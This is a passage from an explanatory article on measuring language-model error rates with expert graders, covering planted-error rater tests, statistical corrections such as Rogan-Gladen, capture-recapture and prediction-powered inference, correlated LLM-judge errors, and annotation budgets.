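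The automatic grader matched experts less well on strong OpenAI models than on others, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' bias toward their own outputs. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three LLM judges gave the same verdict on GDPval tasks 72.3–77.2% of the time, but this agreement doesn't rule out such a bias, because the judges may share preferences that experts don't have.

Some of the experts' disagreement was probably about priorities, since they considered format and style as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Two experts could notice the same mistake and still choose differently. HealthBench's separate criteria make it easier to see what a grader objected to, but they fix the weight of each fault in advance.

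GDPval's method also takes much more expert time to repeat than HealthBench's, because HealthBench's physicians did most of their work once, when they wrote the criteria. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model. Across the 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 expert-hours, per model.

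## How to build expert-graded ground truth for language models at scale

GDPval's method requires 2,000 expert-hours for every model tested, which few teams can spend. Experts can grade a small part of the output, and cheaper raters can grade the rest once the experts have measured the raters' mistakes. Researchers in medicine, translation and model evaluation have tried most of the steps below, though usually one or two at a time.

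### Seven steps

1. Define an error and its severity before anyone starts reading. The two re-checks of MedExpert moved its labels in opposite directions partly because the reviewers used different definitions. If raters record omissions, faulty citations and harmless slips as separate categories, anyone who prefers a narrower definition can recompute the error rate.

2. Sort the items by the knowledge needed to judge them. Medical students outlined breast tumors about as consistently as pathologists did but could not mark dead tissue reliably. A pilot in which experts and cheaper raters label the same items shows which kinds the cheaper raters can handle. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers the common case in which a lone expert has labeled only part of a dataset. It tests whether an LLM or a non-expert matches the expert's labels better, which helps decide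 who should finish the job. A good match also means copying the expert's mistakes.

3. Test every rater on planted errors, because credentials alone are a weak guide to how many errors someone catches.

4. Collect candidate errors from several people and at least one model, all working separately. A single reader misses too much, even a professional. The model's prompt should not say how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-4o the true number raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.81 to nearly 1. The overlap between the errors it described and the real ones hardly changed (0.364 to 0.375), although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did find more of the real errors.

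5. Have experts adjudicate the disputed items and a random sample of the undisputed ones. Suppose raters dispute 1,000 of 10,000 sections. Experts review all of these plus 300 of the other 9,000, and find errors in six of the 300. Each sampled section stands for 30, so the undisputed text contains roughly 180 errors, and plausibly anywhere from 80 to 390. If there are too many disputes to review, the model's confidence can help set priorities. When the models in Nahum and colleagues' study contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

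6. Keep every rater's original label and any later change. Merged labels hide how much the raters overlapped, which researchers need for estimating how many errors everyone missed.

7. Report who judged, with their credentials, subfield, pay, time per item and instructions. For an LLM judge, Fiedler recommends stating whether the published rate is raw or corrected, how many expert labels went into the correction, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals.

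### Testing raters on planted errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with notes on the errors. One dataset has 319 medical exam questions and GPT-4's answers, 80% of which were wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and critiqued GPT-4's answer. They could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

One of the two always came from a pool of nine, whose own answers matched the exam's key 51% to 59% of the time. Seven were doctors licensed in the UK. The remaining two, a doctor still completing UK registration and an overseas surgical resident, tied for second place, so holding a UK license did little to predict who would do well.

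Recchia and colleagues also scored a single clinician on the 222 questions for which at least one of the original two had agreed with the key. This clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and accepted 92% of the correct ones. Among the flawed answers with a recorded error, the clinician's explanation matched that error in only 34%. A rater can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so a test should require raters to explain the error as well as say whether there is one.

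GPT-4 made these errors by itself, so they are realistic but hard to confirm. On 97 of the questions, neither of the original clinicians agreed with the answer key, which may sometimes have been at fault. Planting an error in a solution that experts have already checked avoids this problem. For a set of science questions, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft flawed solutions, then had 20 experts, 17 of them with relevant doctorates, make the flaws subtler. Each flaw had to be able to fool a non-expert with web access, and each solution needed a clear first wrong step. The experts still had to change 165 of the 198 drafts. For a mathematics and science set, manual review left only 95 of 187 questions usable.

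Planted errors can also vary in severity. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model write four increasingly wrong versions of each correct answer. In the mildest version of an answer about US independence, the declaration dates from August 5, 1776. In the most severe, the colonies also break away from Spain. Two evaluators compared these versions with an expert's versions for 20 questions, without knowing which were which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. A graded set like this can show whether a rater misses only small slips or serious errors too. Most planted errors in a test should still imitate mistakes the model under study makes, and errors that adjudicators confirmed in earlier rounds are a good source.

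A test with 50 planted errors measures a sensitivity of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to exclude someone who misses nearly every error, but not to rank two decent raters. The test also needs correct answers, to measure specificity, and should look like ordinary work, because a rater who expects errors may find more than usual. Partway through the medical project, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement across the pool hardly changed.

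### Correcting for a rater's known mistakes

Once a test has measured a rater's sensitivity and specificity, the equation for the measured error rate can be solved for the true one:

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where m is the measured rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for faulty diagnostic tests. If a rater with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 7.5% of answers, the estimate is 0.025 / 0.25 = 10%.

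Dividing by 0.25 also makes the sampling error four times as large. With 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.6 points around the measured 7.5% to ±6.5 points around the corrected 10%.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the sensitivity and specificity as exact. In practice they come from a calibration set, meaning answers that both the experts and the rater have labeled. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. In the terms used here,

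variance of p = [m(1 − m)/n + p² × sens(1 − sens)/n_wrong + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/n_correct] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where n is the number of answers the rater judged, and n_wrong and n_correct count the wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the interval grows to ±17 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If it were really 0.93, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of only 2.2%. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest running a small pilot and then choosing how many calibration answers of each kind to collect. In this example, about 40 wrong and 160 correct answers would be best, but the interval would still be ±15 points. The formula can't rescue a rater this weak.

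Correcting for the judge's errors works much better when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the correction makes the sampling error only about a fifth larger.

Experts who label a calibration set for a judge could instead label a random sample of answers and estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating a judge is the better use of the experts' time. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both for calibration to be better, even if it can judge unlimited answers for free. None of the seven judges tested was good enough at predicting users' votes on Chatbot Arena, although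 Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Using one calibration set for several models reduces the labeling needed, and it works as long as the judge catches the same share of each model's errors. In Fiedler's biology comparison, sharing a set made the error worse. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with a shared calibration set widened the gap to 33 points. Calibrating on each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to show which model was better.

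*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. This should prevent some absurd results if the limits are right.

### Errors that nobody flagged

Two readers' overlap gives a clue to how many errors both missed. Suppose one reader finds 40 errors and another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first reader found 20 of the second reader's 30, or two thirds. If the first reader also found two thirds of all errors, there must be 60:

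total errors = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the readers found 50 different errors and missed an estimated 10. This estimate comes from capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up again. With counts this small, the total is uncertain by about 10 either way.

The estimate is usually too low because some errors are hard for everyone. If there are 100 errors, half plain and half specialist, and two readers each catch 80% of the plain errors and 10% of the specialist ones, each reader finds 45. On average, 32.5 of those are found by both, so the formula estimates 62 errors instead of 100. The readers mostly find the same plain errors, and this large overlap makes the search look more complete than it was.

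False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the flags raised only by the first reader and five of those raised only by the second were mistakes, the earlier estimate of 60 should be 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44. Adjudicators should therefore confirm the flags before anyone applies the formula.

Two doctors checked 2,383 sentences in Recchia and colleagues' surgical dataset. Both found a problem in 598, and only one of them did in another 479. The number of problem sentences that both missed can be estimated from how much their findings overlap, and it comes to at most 96, however the 479 divide between the two doctors. The counts can't establish that the 479 were real errors or that the doctors had no blind spots in common, so the low estimate isn't reassuring on its own. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), on factory inspection,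 notes that this method requires separate counts for each inspector and for both together. It therefore can't be used on a dataset that has only merged labels.

Readers with different strengths give a better estimate. A lung specialist and a pharmacist are less likely to overlook the same things than two general practitioners are.

### A small expert sample and a large judged one

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. A judge labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

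estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample).

If the judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers, and in a sample of 400 of them the judge flags 6% and the experts flag 11%, the estimated error rate is 6% + (11% − 6%) = 11%. This equals the experts' rate because the judge's rate is the same in both sets. If the judge had flagged 7% of all the answers, the estimate would be 12%, because the sample would have contained slightly fewer errors than the full set.

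The width of the interval depends on how often the judge and the experts flag the same answers. Suppose both flag 20 of the 400, the experts alone flag another 24 and the judge alone flags four. The correction is +1 for each of the 24, −1 for each of the four and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 28/400 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, so

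95% interval = 11% ± 1.96 × √(0.0675/400 + 0.0564/10,000) = 11% ± 2.6 points.

The 400 expert labels alone would give ±3.1. If the judge and the experts agreed on only 10 flags, prediction-powered inference would give ±3.4, which is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's contribution according to how informative the judge is.

| Answers flagged by both | Experts alone | Original method | PPI++ |
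|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 400 | ±3.1 | ±2.6 | ±2.5 |
| 10 of 400 | ±3.1 | ±3.4 | ±3.0 |

Using PPI++ with the better judge is equivalent to adding about 200 expert labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner et al. proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller. So PPI++ helps least with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

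The answers that experts grade must be a random sample of the whole set, because a correction based on unusually hard or easy answers would be wrong for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the labels used for the correction must not also be used to train the prediction model. A judge tuned on the 400 expert-graded answers would look more accurate on them than on the other 9,600, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives how many expert labels a study needs and warns that planners who treat model labels as expert labels will collect too few.

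The correction does not carry over to a model with a different error rate. Suppose the next model is wrong 22% of the time, and the judge flags wrong answers and correct answers at the same rates as before. The judge will flag 10.9% of all answers, and adding the old five points gives 15.9%. Rogan–Gladen would recover the 22%, but it gives a wrong estimate too if the judge's rates change with the new model. Fresh expert labels for each new model are therefore the safest choice. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with fresh labels for each model put the right model ahead, though by about 14 points instead of the true 4.8.

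### Combining votes when raters share a blind spot

If several people label every answer, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate their reliability without any expert labels. It alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and estimating each rater's sensitivity and specificity until the estimates stabilize. *NuCLS* used a similar procedure to combine the students' labels.

The method calculates the odds that an answer is wrong by multiplying the overall odds of an error by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each rater who flagged the answer and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each rater who did not. This multiplication is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently.

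In a hypothetical example, four lay raters and one expert label 1,000 answers. All five flag the 50 answers with obvious errors, but only the expert flags another 50 with specialist errors. Because the lay raters all missed the specialist errors, the method counts their agreement as four separate pieces of evidence. It therefore scores the lay raters as perfect and treats the expert's 50 extra flags as false alarms.

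Adding a second expert who also flags the specialist errors lets Dawid–Skene label all 50 answers correctly, because two raters would hardly ever raise false alarms on the same 50 answers by accident. A majority vote still passes all 50, since the three lay raters outnumber the two experts. A panel should therefore include at least two people who can recognize each kind of error.

A panel of LLM judges can have the same problem as the four lay raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The reference standard was the majority label of 100 human annotators. Kohli measured how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

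effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 70.7% for Dawid–Skene. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

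Choosing judges from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judge model and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

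When models discuss their answers, their agreement can hide errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three models, all now outdated, 1,000 labeling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine. After two rounds of discussion, the models were more accurate and agreed almost perfectly, but they still mislabeled some items that at least one of them had initially labeled correctly.

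### What $100,000 buys

Published pay rates for expert annotators are scarce. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labeling by an oncologist at up to $500 an hour. At 29 minutes per answer, the median for Recchia and colleagues' clinicians, each answer would cost about $242, probably near the top of the market. By comparison, *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or four cents each.

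Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of answers to send to experts:

share = √[(judge's cost / expert's cost) × D / (V − D)],

where D is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, and V is the variance of the experts' labels. In the earlier example with 20 shared flags, D is 28/400 = 0.07 and V is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098. The formula gives 2%. With $100,000, the judge would label about 20,100 answers and experts would read 410 of them, taking more than 99% of the money.

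The table compares this with two other ways of spending $100,000, assuming a true error rate of 11%. The lay raters have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.95. Each judgment costs $5, a figure that *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses for human evaluation.

| | Labels | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 414 | 11% ± 3.0 |
| Experts and LLM judge | 410 by experts, 20,100 by the judge | 11% ± 2.6 |
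| Lay raters alone | 20,000 | 7.8% ± 0.4 |

The lay raters give by far the narrowest interval, but it doesn't contain the true rate. They would not be useful in the judge's role either, because they disagree with the experts on about 12% of answers. That is more than V, so under the formula every answer should go to experts.

These figures assume that one expert reading is enough to grade an answer correctly, which is unrealistic if a clinician catches only 44% of flawed answers. With two independent readings per answer and a third for one answer in five, the same budget would cover about 190 expert-graded answers, and the interval would widen to ±3.8 points. The second reading is usually worth the wider interval, because grading more answers once each doesn't catch the errors that a single reading misses. Saving the experts' time helps more than using a cheaper judge. If experts could grade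 an answer in half the time without missing more flaws, the interval with one reading per answer would shrink from ±2.6 to ±1.8 points.

Expert grading is also more useful on answers that the judge is likely to misgrade. Angelopoulos and colleagues send these to experts more often and give each of those expert grades proportionally less weight. Every answer keeps some chance of being graded by an expert, so the estimate stays unbiased. On one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, this reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the "expert" in that test was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the judge had learned to imitate. On question-answering data with human labels, the method was only slightly better than choosing answers at random, because the judge's stated uncertainty poorly predicted its errors.

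*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* divides a query budget among answers, spending more on those whose scores from an LLM judge vary more from one run to the next. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices. Repeated queries average out a judge's random variation, but they don't correct a mistake it makes every time.

### Finding experts and checking their work

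Developers often get annotators through data companies such as Scale AI and Appen, and have to rely on whatever checks these companies make. Prolific reviewed the professional certificates of the general practitioners who adjudicated Cecil and Freedman's medical answers. Surge AI recruited two annotators with "computer programming expertise" for each program in one of Recchia and colleagues' datasets, a description that leaves their level of training and experience unclear. Developers can look up a medical or legal license in a public register. Most other expertise has no register, so how well annotators find planted errors is better evidence of it.

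Even an expert may receive questions outside their subfield. Recchia and colleagues reassigned questions when contractors said they lacked the expertise. Annotators are more likely to say so if they are paid for the items they decline.

Nahum and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that crowd workers increasingly rely on language models. They disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut on their task page, which slows down pasting questions into a chatbot but doesn't stop anyone from photographing the screen. If annotators consult the same model that serves as the judge, the two will agree more often and miss the same errors, so every estimate that compares them will look better than it should. One possible check is to include questions that popular chatbots get wrong in a recognizable way and see which annotators repeat the mistake.

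Asking graders for evidence also makes careless work harder. The programmers had to supply four tests that a correct program passes or one test that a faulty program fails. Doctors could cite a source that contradicts a claim, although this takes time, and sound clinical knowledge is sometimes hard to cite.

Preference data need different checks, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often they repeat their choice. In its model, careless annotators choose at random, so someone who is careless on a fifth of the items would repeat their choice on 82% of clear-cut pairs, while a careful annotator would repeat it on all of them. This check can detect carelessness but not lack of expertise, because a lay rater who always prefers the confident wrong answer would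 also repeat their choices.

Liu and colleagues also found that quality-based pay needs fewer checked items to work well when it rises steadily with an annotator's score than when it is a single bonus for passing a threshold.

### What medical imaging makes easier

When radiologists check every chest X-ray for the same four findings, leaving "fracture" unmarked means that they saw none. An unmarked sentence in a chatbot's answer is harder to interpret because the expert may have checked it, skimmed it or decided that a problem was too small to mention. Requiring a verdict on every sentence helps, but it doesn't cover information that the answer left out. With a list of points that a good answer must contain, like HealthBench's criteria, graders can catch the omissions that the list's writers anticipated.

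Open-ended text also makes it harder to count errors. Two radiologists who mark the same rib have found the same fracture, but two doctors can object to the same sentence for different reasons. Capture–recapture only works if someone decides which objections refer to the same error. If an LLM does the matching, its mistakes also affect the estimated number of errors.

Finally, an eye photograph with an adjudicated grade can be used to test new software for years, whereas every new language model writes new answers that need grading. Repeating the worked example, with its 10,000 judged answers and 400 expert readings, would cost about $97,000 per model, or nearly $1.2 million a year for a developer with a new model every month. The questions, guidelines and planted errors can be reused, but the labels on old answers provide little information about the new ones.

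The experts also change. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, acknowledges that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organization loses access to the original experts. One remedy is to mix some previously graded answers in with the new ones without telling the panel. Suppose last year's experts flagged 11% of the old model's answers, and this year's experts flag 15% of those same answers and 13% of the new model's. The new model is probably better, although comparing 13% with last year's 11% would suggest that it is worse.
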